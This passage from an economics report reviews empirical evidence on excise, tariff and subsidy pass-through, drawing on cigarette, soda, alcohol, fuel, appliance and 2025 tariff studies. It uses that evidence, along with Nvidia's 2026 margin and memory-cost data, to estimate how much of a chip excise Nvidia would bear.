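Cigarettes are a better test than refineries of how an excise affects prices when buyers can adjust, since the refinery evidence is about sellers who can't. *Who Pays Cigarette Taxes?* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu, 2010) used a national survey of about 60,000 American smokers from 2003, 2006 and 2007. The smokers reported what they had paid for their last pack or carton, after discounts. Those in states with a tax $1 higher paid $1.02 more per pack on average (standard error $0.06).

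That average hides large differences between smokers.

| Type of purchase | Average price per pack, 2003 | Pass-through rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single packs | $3.49 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Cartons in the smoker's own state | $2.51 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Cartons in another state | $2.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The tax in the last row is the one in the state where the smoker bought the carton. Smokers who crossed a border paid a lower tax than at home, and sellers absorbed most of that lower tax. Stores that compete for bargain hunters are less able to raise their prices than a corner shop selling one pack at a time.

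The comparison mostly covers different states at the same time, and states with high taxes may have expensive cigarettes for other reasons. When DeCicca and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between states, the estimated rates were somewhat lower. Smokers also choose whether to buy cartons, and a special tax on cartons might lead them to buy something else. The 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that sellers would absorb a fifth of such a tax.

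Harding, Leibtag and Lovenheim (2012), in *The Heterogeneous Geographic and Socioeconomic Incidence of Cigarette Taxes*, used records of household purchases from 2006 and 2007 rather than people's recollections. They estimated that prices rose by about 86 cents on average for each dollar of tax, though the amount differed significantly depending on whether a lower-tax state was nearby.

Hyperscalers buy chips in bulk and have alternatives, so a seller that can quote each customer a different price would absorb more of a tax for them than for a small cloud company. Nvidia says it charges everyone on the same basis, which would leave less room for a gap like the one between cigarette packs and cartons.

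Philadelphia collects a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce on sweetened drinks from distributors. Shoppers could avoid the tax by driving out of the city. *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2020) compared prices and sales of several thousand drinks in stores in and around the city. Stores passed on 97% of the tax on average, which raised prices by 34%.

Sales in the city fell by 46%, but Seiler and colleagues found that shopping outside the city offset more than half of this, leaving a net fall of 22%. Dividing the fall in sales by the rise in price gives a rough elasticity of 1.4 for drinks sold in Philadelphia, but only about 0.6 for drinks bought by people who used to shop there. An American chip tax could also make demand look more responsive to price than it is if companies moved some of their data centers abroad.

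It is odd that the price rose by nearly the whole tax when so many customers were leaving. One possible reason is that the big drinks companies lose little when a shopper buys the same bottle a few miles away, because they also sell in the suburbs, where the tax doesn't apply. City stores do lose the sale, but their margins may be too thin to absorb a tax of about a third of the price. If the United States were the only country with an excise, Nvidia would be in a similar position to the drinks companies, because it would still earn its margin on a chip that went to a Canadian data center.

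### Round prices and the shops in between

Several estimates of pass-through for alcohol taxes are well above 1, meaning that prices rose by more than the tax. Much of the excess may come from sellers setting prices that end in 99 cents, though market power combined with a certain kind of demand curve could produce the same pattern.

*Discrete Prices and the Incidence and Efficiency of Excise Taxes* (Conlon and Rao, 2019) studied tax increases on spirits in three states, using checkout data from 34 stores in Connecticut, 884 in Illinois and 310 in Louisiana. The taxes rose by 24 cents a liter in Connecticut, $1.07 in Illinois and 14 cents in Louisiana. The paper estimated seven pass-through rates (the price increase per dollar of added tax) over three months, for different states and bottle sizes. Five were significantly above 1, and closer to 2 than to 1.

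Smaller tax increases had higher pass-through rates. A line fitted to all the data puts the rate at 1.76 − 0.51 × the tax increase in dollars per bottle, which is about 1.76 for a tiny increase and 1.25 for a $1 increase.

Conlon and Rao found that 91% of prices in Connecticut ended in 99 cents, as did about four fifths of prices in the other two states. When stores changed a price, they usually moved it by a whole dollar. In the quarter when Connecticut's tax rose, nearly 60% of prices there didn't change.

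Suppose a tax adds 25 cents to the cost of a bottle. If 40% of bottles go up by $1 and the rest stay the same, the average increase is 40 cents and the pass-through rate is 1.6. If only 20% go up, the rate is 0.8. Neither rate is good evidence of the curvature of demand. A slightly larger tax can also push many bottles at once past the point where sellers raise the price. In Conlon and Rao's simulations, raising the tax by 52 cents a liter instead of 37.5 cents makes the economic loss per dollar of revenue ten times larger.

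A fixed price can also keep pass-through at zero for a while. When the US taxed soft drinks during the First World War, Coca-Cola absorbed the whole tax and kept the price of a Coke at a nickel.

Prices ending in 99 matter less for accelerators, because cloud companies negotiate prices for thousands of racks. But chip companies also change prices in steps, when they sign new contracts or launch a new generation of chips. Measured pass-through could therefore be 0 between two steps and well above 1 just after a step.

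*Wholesale Prices, Retail Prices and the Lumpy Pass-Through of Alcohol Taxes*, an early draft by Conlon and Rao (2016), used the prices that wholesalers charge stores for spirits, which Connecticut publishes. The pass-through rate for wholesale prices was 1.30 after one month (standard error 0.37) and 0.81 after six (0.26). For a standard 750 ml bottle, the rate for store prices was 2.08 (0.50). These estimates are rough, but they suggest that stores, rather than their suppliers, caused most of the price increase beyond the tax itself.

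Even the wholesale figures don't show how distillers changed their prices, because state law keeps distillers and wholesalers separate. Retailers' market power can also affect how much of a tax reaches buyers. In Spain, the pump price of diesel rises by almost exactly the tax on average, but the increase at individual filling stations ranges from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the tax and is larger where fewer brands compete.

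Cigarettes in the early 1980s offer rare evidence of how manufacturers themselves priced around a tax increase. Congress had scheduled an increase in the federal cigarette tax for January 1983, and wholesale prices began to climb the previous autumn. Manufacturers announced six industry-wide price increases between August 1982 and December 1983. From 1981 to 1986, manufacturers' own increases raised cigarette prices more than the federal tax did.

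This looks like the earlier example of two companies that raise their prices together when a tax arrives and end up with higher profits. But these companies might have raised prices anyway, so it doesn't prove that the tax was the cause. The effect also depends on having several sellers of similar size that watch each other closely. Nvidia is much larger than AMD, so it has less need of a tax to get AMD to charge more.

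### Cars, appliances and medical devices

Cars, like accelerators, last for years, whereas people buy fuel and cigarettes every week. Three companies made most of the cars sold in the United States in 1965, when Congress cut many federal excises. The Senate Finance Committee (1965) estimated the cuts at about $4.7 billion a year once they had all taken effect. The *Excise Tax Reduction Act of 1965* lowered the tax on manufacturers' sales of passenger cars from 10% to 7% immediately and scheduled further cuts to 6% in 1966, 4% in 1967 and 2% in 1968.

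Brownlee and Perry (1967) found that most manufacturers of the goods affected lowered their prices by the full amount of the excise cut, though some lowered them by less. The first step of the cut was worth $60 on a car that a manufacturer sold for $2,000. Due (1954) suggested that prices of electrical appliances fell by more than that year's cut in their excise.

These results are some of the most relevant to Nvidia, because they concern durable goods, national taxes and large manufacturers. They are also among the least certain, because a federal tax changes for every car in the country on the same day, leaving no untaxed American cars to compare with. Costs, wages and models were also changing, so it is hard to separate a 3% price cut from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

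Buyers of durable goods can also choose when to buy. A family that knew the car tax would fall again in January 1966 could wait a few months. With a new chip excise, cloud companies would want to take delivery before it started. If the factories were already full, the companies would bid against each other for the last untaxed chips. Prices might therefore rise before the tax began, and comparing prices just before and just after it started would understate pass-through.

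Of the products in this section, medical devices are the most similar to accelerators. They include expensive equipment that large organizations buy, and many of their makers have high gross margins. The United States charged a 2.3% excise on their sale from 2013 to 2015, but there seems to be no sound estimate of how it affected prices.

The Congressional Research Service (2015), in *The Medical Device Excise Tax*, used economic theory to predict that buyers would pay most of the tax and that output would fall by no more than 0.2%. The tax rate was low, about half of the industry's output was exempt, and demand for health care isn't very sensitive to price.

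The industry disagreed about who would pay. It argued that hospitals and other large purchasers could refuse to pay higher prices, delay big purchases or switch to cheaper products, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation. Part of the reply was that strong buyers might instead make price increases more likely. If they had already bargained away all the manufacturers' extra profits, the manufacturers would have to charge more to cover the tax and stay in business.

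That reply wouldn't work for Nvidia, whose high margins show that its customers haven't bargained away its profits.

The device tax's rate was so low that its effect on prices was almost impossible to measure. For the hypothetical chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a 2.3% tax would raise the price by 0.3% if demand is linear and by 2.3% if its elasticity is constant. An economist would have to detect that two-point difference while prices were also changing because hospitals were buying new models on new terms every year.

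### The estimates side by side

| Tax | Study | Price measured | Pass-through rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state diesel taxes, all months | Marion and Muehlegger | Pump | 1.08 (0.07) |
| US state diesel taxes, refineries above 95% | Marion and Muehlegger | Pump | 0.58 (0.26) |
| US state gasoline taxes | Marion and Muehlegger | Pump | About 1 |
| German fuel tax cut, 2022 | Gregor and Haucap | Fuel, weighted by sales | 0.70 gasoline, 0.58 diesel |
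| US state cigarette taxes, survey | DeCicca and colleagues | Price smokers reported | 1.02 (0.06) |
| US state cigarette taxes, purchase records | Harding and colleagues | Price households paid | 0.86 |
| Spirits taxes in three states | Conlon and Rao | Shop | 1.25 for a $1 tax, higher for smaller taxes |
| Connecticut spirits tax, after six months | Conlon and Rao | Wholesale | 0.81 (0.26) |
| Philadelphia drinks tax | Seiler and colleagues | Shop | 0.97 |
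| US excise cuts, 1965 | Brownlee and Perry | Manufacturers' goods | 1 for most manufacturers |

### Which of these markets resemble accelerators?

Nvidia would not necessarily pass on a whole tax, even though most of the rates in the table are close to 1. Philadelphia accounts for a tiny part of Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's sales. If the two companies keep charging distributors the same price there as everywhere else, and distributors and stores compete on thin margins, the shelf price will rise by about the amount of the tax, whether the drinks companies' own margins are 10% or 75%.

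State taxes on cigarettes and spirits have the same weakness. A U.S. excise would cover a large part of Nvidia's sales, so Nvidia would have to reconsider its own price. The national taxes are therefore a better comparison, even though economists have measured their effects less precisely.

Even a manufacturer's pass-through rate of 1 wouldn't show how much profit it lost, because a competitive industry with spare capacity and a monopolist facing exponential demand would both have that rate.

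Cigarettes are probably the closest match to AI chips in number of sellers and size of margins, since a few companies make most of them and they cost little to produce. But cigarettes are sold to individuals who smoke out of habit, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are hyperscalers. Hospital groups are the most similar buyers in these studies, but there is no reliable evidence of how much of the medical device tax hospitals paid.

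Only the fuel studies offer much evidence on scarce capacity, and their support for the idea that sellers pay the tax is mixed. The diesel estimate of 0.58 and the German results support it, but the US gasoline results do not. Chip supply is probably tighter than fuel supply was in these studies. A refinery running at 95% of capacity can still produce a little more, and fuel companies can draw on storage and imports, but the accelerator shortage is worldwide. If Nvidia already charges as much as the market will bear, this tighter supply should push the pass-through rate for chips below 0.58.

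However, the fuel studies are a poor guide if Nvidia is rationing its chips. Filling stations can change their prices every day and usually serve anyone willing to pay. None of these studies covers a product that its maker was rationing.

A percentage tax should raise prices by less than a fixed tax per unit. The state taxes on fuel, cigarettes and spirits, and Philadelphia's tax on drinks, were all fixed amounts per gallon, pack or ounce. The car tax was a percentage, but carmakers had much thinner margins than Nvidia has, and the type of tax matters less when margins are thin. If a monopolist with spare capacity and linear demand sold a product for $100 that cost $80 to make, a 10% tax would raise its price by $4, compared with $1.25 for the earlier chip that cost $25.

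## What do tariffs and investment subsidies show about equipment prices?

Tariffs and investment subsidies provide some of the evidence that excises don't, because they are national policies and often apply to machinery that businesses buy.

A tariff affects the buyer of an imported machine the same way an excise would. But it doesn't apply to machines made at home, so domestic manufacturers can raise their prices without owing any tax, which they couldn't do under an excise on every sale. Foreign sellers can also send their goods to other countries, which leaves buyers bearing more of the tax. Chip companies could do the same if only one country had an excise.

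### Washing machines

Samsung and LG faced three rounds of American restrictions on imported washing machines between 2012 and 2018. *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020) estimates how each round affected prices, using other appliances as a comparison.

In the 2012 round, the United States put antidumping duties (tariffs on goods that a government considers unfairly cheap) on washers from South Korea. Samsung and LG moved production for the American market to China. When the United States put similar duties on Chinese washers in 2016, the companies moved it again, to Thailand and Vietnam. Washer prices fell or barely changed both times.

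The 2018 tariffs applied to washers from nearly every country, so manufacturers could no longer avoid tariffs by moving production to another exporting country. The rate was 20% on the first 1.2 million washers imported each year and 50% on the rest. Washer prices rose by nearly 12%, and so did the prices of clothes dryers, which weren't subject to the tariffs.

Americans often buy a washer and dryer as a matching pair, and stores tend to charge the same price for each. Suppose a tariff costs the seller $100 per washer, and the seller adds $60 to the price of each machine. A customer who buys the pair pays $120 more, so the pass-through rate is 1.2. An economist who looked only at washers would calculate a rate of 0.6.

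Flaaen and colleagues found that prices rose by more than 1% for each 1% of tariff when they included dryers and the price increases of American brands. In a 2019 draft, they put the figure between 1.1% and 2.3% and estimated that consumers paid about $1.5 billion more a year, though the tariff raised only about $82 million in revenue. Most of the extra spending was on machines that were not subject to a tariff.

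In *Washing Machine Prices Put Economists Through the Wringer*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which supports tariffs, objected that laundry equipment was 5.5% cheaper in mid-2020 than in January 2017. But prices had been falling by about 2.3% a year before 2017, and at that rate they would have been about 8% lower by mid-2020. This rough comparison suggests the tariffs were still keeping prices up, but by only about 2%. By then Samsung and LG had opened factories in the United States, and the tariff rates had come down.

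Nvidia couldn't avoid an excise on sales by moving production, because the tax wouldn't depend on where the chip was made. But if the excise covered only chips, Nvidia could spread the cost over other products, as the appliance makers did, by raising the price of the switches and cables it sells with the chips. An ad valorem tax would give it an extra reason, since each dollar it moved from the chip's price to the switch's price would reduce the tax. Economists would therefore need the price of the whole rack to measure pass-through accurately.

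The pass-through rate above 1 is harder to apply to Nvidia because it partly reflects price increases by companies that owed no tariff, and because no washing-machine maker was short of parts for years at a time.

### Who paid the tariffs of 2018 and 2019?

The United States also put tariffs on steel, aluminum and a wide range of Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. In *Who's Paying for the US Tariffs?*, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2020) used monthly customs records for about 16,000 product categories to compare price changes for goods that faced a new tariff with price changes for the same goods from other countries. The pass-through rate, measured at the border, was slightly below 1 for the first few months and indistinguishable from 1 after about four.

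A customs price is the value of a shipment divided by its quantity, so it can change just because importers switch to cheaper versions of a product. *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using government survey data that follow the prices of individual goods. It estimated that after a year, a 20% tariff lowered the price Chinese exporters received by 1.1% and raised the importer's total cost by 18.9%.

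These results surprised many economists, because the United States buys enough of the world's goods that its tariffs should push down the prices foreign sellers receive. One possible explanation is that many of the exporters were manufacturers with thin margins, so a price cut large enough to offset a 25% tariff would have left them selling at a loss. If so, the results are weak evidence of how a company with Nvidia's margins would respond.

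Companies also respond differently to different kinds of cost. A stronger dollar makes foreign goods cheaper to produce in dollar terms, but Cavallo and colleagues estimated that a 20% rise in the dollar would reduce import prices by only 4.4%. They suggest that exporters may expect exchange rates to reverse sooner than tariffs.

Steel was the main exception to full pass-through. American buyers bore nearly the whole tariff at first, but a year later foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to bear about half of it. Steel imports therefore fell much less than imports of other goods with new tariffs.

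A steel mill is expensive to leave idle and takes years to build, so steelmakers, like a chip company with a fixed supply, may accept a lower price to keep producing. Export prices may take time to fall because of long contracts, a reason Amiti and colleagues mention. If Nvidia already charged the market-clearing price, buyers could likewise pay an excise at first, with sellers paying more of it as new contracts replaced old ones.

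The comparison with steel works better for a tax on most of the world's chips than for one country's tax. The world had more steelmaking capacity than it needed in 2018, so a mill that lost American orders couldn't easily replace them. Nvidia has customers waiting in many countries, so it could more easily replace orders lost to a single country's tax.

Cavallo and colleagues also found that exporters absorbed more of a tariff on standardized goods, which buyers could easily find elsewhere, than on differentiated goods, whose makers offer distinct products. Standardized goods include farm products and raw materials.

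| Who faced the tariff | Type of good | Share the exporter absorbed after a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exporters to the United States | Differentiated | 4% | 3 points |
| Chinese exporters to the United States | Standardized | 27% | 10 points |
| American exporters to countries that retaliated | Differentiated | 9% | 10 points |
| American exporters to countries that retaliated | Standardized | 38% | 15 points |

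Chinese importers could avoid the retaliatory tariff on American soybeans by buying Brazilian ones. If an excise covered all accelerators, buyers' only untaxed alternative would be chips already in use. Accelerators are also highly differentiated, because customers write software for a particular company's chips. Both facts suggest that buyers would pay most of the tax, though none of the goods in these comparisons was known to be in short supply.

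### Were the 2025 tariffs any different?

The tariffs of 2025 were larger and covered nearly every country. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) reports that the average official rate rose from about 3% in January 2025 to about 16% in September. It had fallen to about 13% by February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs didn't authorize them.

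Importers actually paid about 8.5% that month, because of exemptions, delays and a shift toward goods with lower tariffs. If buyers bear 90% of an 8.5% tariff, the price they pay rises by about 7.7%. Dividing that increase by the official rate of 13% would give a pass-through rate of only 0.59, not 0.9. The same mistake would be easy to make with a chip excise that exempted some buyers or existing orders.

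Most studies of the 2025 tariffs that use the rates importers paid find almost the same pass-through as in 2018. Amiti and colleagues put it at about 90% at the border over 12 months. Gopinath and Neiman, in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, estimate 92%. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, in *Tariffs in 2025* (2026), also prefer 90%, within a range of 80% to 100% depending on the method and period. *America's Own Goal* (2026), from the Kiel Institute, examined more than 25 million shipments and, according to SGI Europe, found a rate of 96%, with exporters holding their prices even as American import volumes collapsed.

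The foreign share of the tariff burden grew during the year. PYMNTS's *Tariff Burden Shifts as Foreign Exporters Cut Prices, NY Fed Says* reports that it was 6% from January to August, 8% in September and October, and 14% in November.

Freund (2026), in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, reached a very different conclusion. She estimates that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50% of the tariffs, and that the dominant exporters of each product absorbed 50% to 65%.

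Much of the gap comes from how the studies average their results. If nine countries each sell $1 million of a product to the United States and pass on the whole tariff, while a tenth sells $91 million and passes on 40%, the average pass-through is 94% across countries but only 45% across dollars of trade. Freund weighted by dollars in *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, which reports that 1% of product categories account for more than half of American imports. South Korean carmakers, for example, cut their prices by 12% when their tariff rose by 22 percentage points.

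Freund suggests that dominant exporters have room to cut prices because their costs are low and their markups are large. Most tariffs are percentages, and sellers with large margins tend to pass on less of a percentage tax, although large profits alone wouldn't lead them to cut prices.

If that explains Freund's results, they are better evidence about Nvidia than the higher estimates are. But the dominant exporters she studies are countries, not companies. Even if China supplies most of the toys that Americans buy, they come from many competing factories, and none of them controls the price. Those factories may have cut prices because they couldn't sell as many toys anywhere else. Nvidia has much more control over its price and far more customers abroad.

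Durante and York raise two other doubts in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*. Freund's prices are calculated from customs values and quantities, so part of the apparent price cut may come from Americans buying cheaper versions of the same product. Some of the foreign exporters belong to American companies, so their losses can still fall on American shareholders.

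Data that follow individual goods also weigh against Freund. UChicago News' *Who's really paying for the Trump administration tariffs?* reports that Gopinath and Neiman used such data for 44 sectors and found pass-through of 90% to 114% in the ten sectors with the largest tariff increases. But Durante and York cite work by Ganapati and Hottman that lowers estimated pass-through for 2018 and 2019 from nearly complete to 60%. When tariffs reduce orders, exporters ship smaller batches at a higher cost per unit. An exporter that keeps its price the same then absorbs a loss that customs records don't show.

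These methods also have a gap that better weighting can't fix. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal note that they compare goods with different tariffs, so they miss any effect common to all goods. If the tariffs led every exporter to cut prices by 3%, the comparison wouldn't show it. An excise on all accelerators would create the same problem.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the government is refunding the tariffs to the importers that paid them. As Durante and York explain, exporters that had cut their prices get nothing back. If a court struck down a chip excise, Nvidia could likewise receive a refund of tax it had passed on to its customers.

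### From the border to the store

When a tariff raises a store's costs, the store has to decide how much more to charge, as a cloud company would if an excise raised the price of its chips.

In 2018 and 2019, stores absorbed most of the increase in their costs from tariffs, at least for a while. Cavallo and colleagues collected online prices for more than 90,000 products from two large American retailers. A 20% tariff raised the retail price of an affected product by only 0.7% relative to other products. If a toy cost the store $50 and sold for $100, the tariff would raise the store's cost by about $9.45 and the retail price by only 70 cents.

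Cavallo and colleagues checked whether the retailers had instead raised the prices of untaxed goods, which would hide the effect of the tariffs. They compared 2,436 identical products that one retailer sold in both the United States and Canada, and found that prices rose only slightly faster in the United States. The retailers had stocked up before the tariffs began and bought more from countries other than China.

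Stores passed more of the 2025 tariffs on to shoppers. Reason's *Federal Reserve* (2026) describes a study in which three Federal Reserve economists estimate that the tariffs raised the prices of consumer goods, excluding food and energy, by 3.1%. After seven months, the increase was consistent with stores passing on every dollar of the tariffs. This time, stores had fewer tariff-free countries to buy from, and their competitors faced similar costs.

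Amiti and colleagues found that a 10% tariff on all imports raises consumer goods prices by about 2.6% over a year. Consumers may still pay more than 26% of the tariff, because many consumer goods are made in the United States, and about half of a typical retail price covers transport, wholesalers and the store. For example, if a toy is imported for $50 and sells for $100, a 10% tariff passed through in full adds $5, or 5%, to the retail price.

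Of the 2.6%, about 1.7 percentage points come directly from imported goods. Another 0.8 points come from American manufacturers that use imported parts, and 0.2 points from American manufacturers that raise their markups because imports have become more expensive. Import prices rise almost immediately, but manufacturers take nine to twelve months to pass on the higher cost of their parts.

A cloud company, like those manufacturers, uses a taxed good to produce something else. Rents for computing power might therefore stay the same for most of a year after an excise began, even if cloud companies eventually passed it on. If chips were still scarce by then, rents might not rise at all.

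### Subsidies for buying equipment

A subsidy is a tax in reverse. Suppose the government gives buyers $20 for each circuit board in the earlier competitive market. Buyers want more boards, and the price rises from $100 to $105 as manufacturers expand. Buyers keep $15 of the subsidy and sellers get $5, the same split as for the $20 tax. If manufacturers couldn't make any more boards, buyers would bid the price up to $120 and sellers would get the whole subsidy.

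The investment tax credit let American companies subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. Congress introduced it in 1962, later repealed and reinstated it, and abolished it in 1986. Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, used these changes to study how the credit affected the prices of different kinds of equipment.

Goolsbee found that a 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, and that the effect lasted several years. A machine that cost $100 without the credit would cost $103.50 to $107 with it. The credit would be worth about $10.50, so the supplier would capture between a third and two thirds of it. Some of the gain went to workers in the equipment industry through higher wages.

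The price increases were largest for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. Nvidia has a long backlog, and its main rivals are also short of capacity. If a tax works like a subsidy in reverse, Goolsbee's results suggest that Nvidia would bear a large share of an excise, perhaps a larger share than the average supplier in the study.

They are also some evidence against the idea that a company with unfilled orders would pass on the whole tax. Equipment makers with backlogs charged more when the government subsidized their customers, so their prices did depend on what customers could pay. But a company that raises its price when buyers get a subsidy won't necessarily cut it when buyers are taxed, especially if it still has more orders than it can fill.

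Later research questioned Goolsbee's results. Karl Whelan argued in 1999 that materials prices explained the increases, because the credit was generous in the 1970s, when materials were also getting more expensive. Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard compared several countries and found that a country's own tax incentives had little effect on what its companies paid for equipment. If manufacturers sell the same machine around the world, one country's subsidy doesn't raise total demand for it by much.

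### Why did a later subsidy leave prices unchanged?

*Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) studies a tax break called bonus depreciation. American companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profits over several years. Under a 2002 law, they could deduct 30% of the cost immediately, and Congress raised this to 50% in 2003. The policy ended after 2004.

Only equipment and structures with a tax life of 20 years or less qualified for the subsidy. Among these, assets with longer lives benefited more because companies would otherwise have waited longer for the deductions. House and Shapiro compared investment and prices across types of capital that received different benefits. Investment rose sharply in the types that benefited most, but they found no sign that market prices rose with the subsidy. They estimated a supply elasticity of 6 to 14, compared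 with Goolsbee's estimate of about 1.

| | Goolsbee | House and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Investment tax credit, 1962 to 1986 | Bonus depreciation, 2001 to 2004 |
| Effect on equipment prices | 3.5% to 7% for a 10% credit | None detected |
| Estimated supply elasticity | About 1 | 6 to 14 |

Spare capacity could explain much of the difference. After the 2001 recession, many US factories still had idle machinery when bonus depreciation began, so equipment makers could fill new orders without raising prices. They also faced more foreign competition than in the 1960s and 1970s.

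The later subsidy was also much smaller. At a 35% tax rate and 5% interest, a 50% bonus was worth about 6% of the price of equipment with a 20-year tax life, but only about 1.4% for computers, which have a five-year life. Even if suppliers had captured half of that, computer prices would have risen by 0.7%, which would have been hard to detect while computers were changing so quickly. Official price data may also miss discounts that suppliers offer to individual customers.

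The result is more puzzling because bonus depreciation was temporary. A company that plans to use a power line for 40 years loses little by buying it a year early, so a temporary subsidy should bring forward a huge number of orders. House and Shapiro show that the cost of getting long-lived equipment into use should then rise by the full amount of the subsidy, however elastic supply is.

But that extra cost doesn't have to appear in the supplier's price. Companies that rush to install equipment may pay more for overtime, construction and disruption to their normal work. House and Shapiro suggest that either such costs used up the subsidy or errors in the price data hid the price increase.

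Something similar could happen with data centers. If cloud companies can buy plenty of chips but can't get enough electricity or buildings to run them, a chip subsidy would mostly raise what they pay for power and construction. A chip excise could likewise reduce what they offer for scarce sites, so landowners would bear part of the tax. Nvidia would bear more of it if chips were the tighter limit.

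A temporary chip excise, however, probably wouldn't make many buyers wait. Accelerators lose value much faster than power lines, and a cloud company that could recover a chip's cost in a year or two would give up far more by waiting a year than it would save by avoiding a 10% tax.

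## What happened when Nvidia's costs rose and its China sales were charged?

Nvidia has already faced charges and cost increases similar to a chip tax. In 2026, higher memory prices noticeably raised its cost of making each accelerator, which affects the most profitable price in the same way as a fixed tax per chip. The US government has also charged Nvidia for selling chips to China, first through a share of revenue and then through a tariff. These cases provide evidence about Nvidia itself rather than refineries or cigarette makers, but they are harder to interpret than they first appear.

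### The memory shock of 2026

In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), from late 2025, Colette Kress says that input costs are rising and that Nvidia is working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies. The margin was 73.4% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and Nvidia reported 75% for both of the quarters that ended in April and July 2026.

On 22 August, Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would pay more for servers containing its chips. Prices would rise by more than 15% "in many cases", starting with systems shipped in early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), which carried the story. The increase depended on the generation of chip and the amount of memory. The companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle sent the notices of the increases, and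 Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

Four days later, on its August call, Nvidia told investors that its margin would fall. Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She expected the margin to drop in two steps and then recover slightly in fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027, as "executed price increases" took effect. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Huang described this as getting the bad news over with at once.

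| Period | Forecast in August | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ending October 2026 | 74%, give or take half a point | 74.8% (actual) |
| Quarter ending January 2027 | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72% (November forecast) |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72% to 73% | None in the November release |

The November forecast comes from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces Nvidia's press release. Shilov reports that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

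The October margin beat the forecast, perhaps because Nvidia was still using memory it had bought earlier. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, compared with direct costs of about $24 billion for that quarter. Companies normally record what they paid for parts as a cost when they sell the finished product, so Nvidia's margin can stay high for months after memory prices rise. A chip excise would show up much sooner, because Nvidia would owe it on each sale.

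Memory makers gained what Nvidia and its customers lost. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's quarterly revenue reached $54.2 billion, almost five times the figure a year earlier, with a gross margin of 87%. That margin is higher than Nvidia's, and it means Micron's direct costs were only about $13 for every $100 it charged, so most of the price was scarcity rent. Micron expects supply to get even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

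### What the margin forecasts imply

The chip described earlier costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a 75% margin. If its margin falls to 71.5% at the same price, its cost must have risen to $28.50, and Nvidia absorbs the extra $3.50. That margin is the middle of the forecast for the January quarter, when Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue. An extra cost of 3.5% of that revenue would be about $4.6 billion.

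The margin then recovers to 72.5%, the middle of the range for fiscal 2028. This could happen if the cost has risen by $3.45 in total and Nvidia raises its price by the same amount. The chip would then cost $28.45 and sell for $103.45, a pass-through rate of 1.

Nvidia might instead raise its price by 15%, in line with the Bloomberg report. A $115 chip with a margin of 72.5% costs $31.60 to make, so the cost has risen by about $6.60 and the pass-through rate is nearly 2.3. As long as customers kept buying, Nvidia would earn $83 on each chip, up from $75 before the shock, even though its margin had fallen.

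So the same margin is consistent with very different pass-through rates. The forecast range of 72% to 73% adds uncertainty even if the cost increase is known exactly.

| Rise in cost | Price at a 72.5% margin | Pass-through rate | Rate if the margin is 72% to 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $100.00 | 0 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| $3.45 | $103.45 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| $5.00 | $109.10 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
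| $6.60 | $114.90 | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

An outsider would need to know how much more Nvidia is paying for memory to choose a row, but its contracts are confidential. If memory made up half of Nvidia's direct costs before the shock, a $3.45 increase would mean memory prices rose 28%, and a $6.60 increase would mean they rose 53%. Neither seems implausible when a memory maker's revenue has grown to five times its earlier level.

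Nvidia's forecasts make it unlikely that the company is applying a fixed percentage markup to its costs. A monopolist facing demand with constant elasticity would do that, raising its price by $4 for each extra dollar of cost and keeping its margin at 75%. Nvidia expects a lower margin than that even after its price increases.

They also weakly suggest a pass-through rate above 1. If costs in the January quarter are already $3.50 higher per $100 of sales, and memory gets more expensive in 2027, as Kress expects, the total increase will be more than $3.50. To reach a 72.5% margin, Nvidia would then have to raise its price by more than its costs rose. This fits the theory that a seller with large margins can pass on more than the full amount of a tax. But the calculation wrongly assumes that Nvidia keeps selling the same product.

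### New products and other companies' parts

Nvidia started shipping its Vera Rubin systems in August, just as memory costs began to affect its forecasts. Shilov puts Vera Rubin revenue in the October quarter at $20 billion, or nearly a fifth of data-center sales. If the older products have a margin of 75% and Vera Rubin has a margin of 68%, Nvidia's overall margin will fall to 71.5% when Vera Rubin reaches half of sales, even without a change in any product's cost or price.

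Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia's rack systems combine processors, memory and networking, which have different cost structures. Nvidia didn't disclose how many Vera Rubin systems it had shipped or their average price, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the new product from the effect of memory.

Margins also move for other reasons. Nvidia's margin, excluding some accounting items, rose from 72.5% in the July quarter of 2025 to 75% in the same quarter of 2026, while its input costs were going up. That 2.5-point increase is as large as the fall Nvidia now expects between mid-2026 and fiscal 2028.

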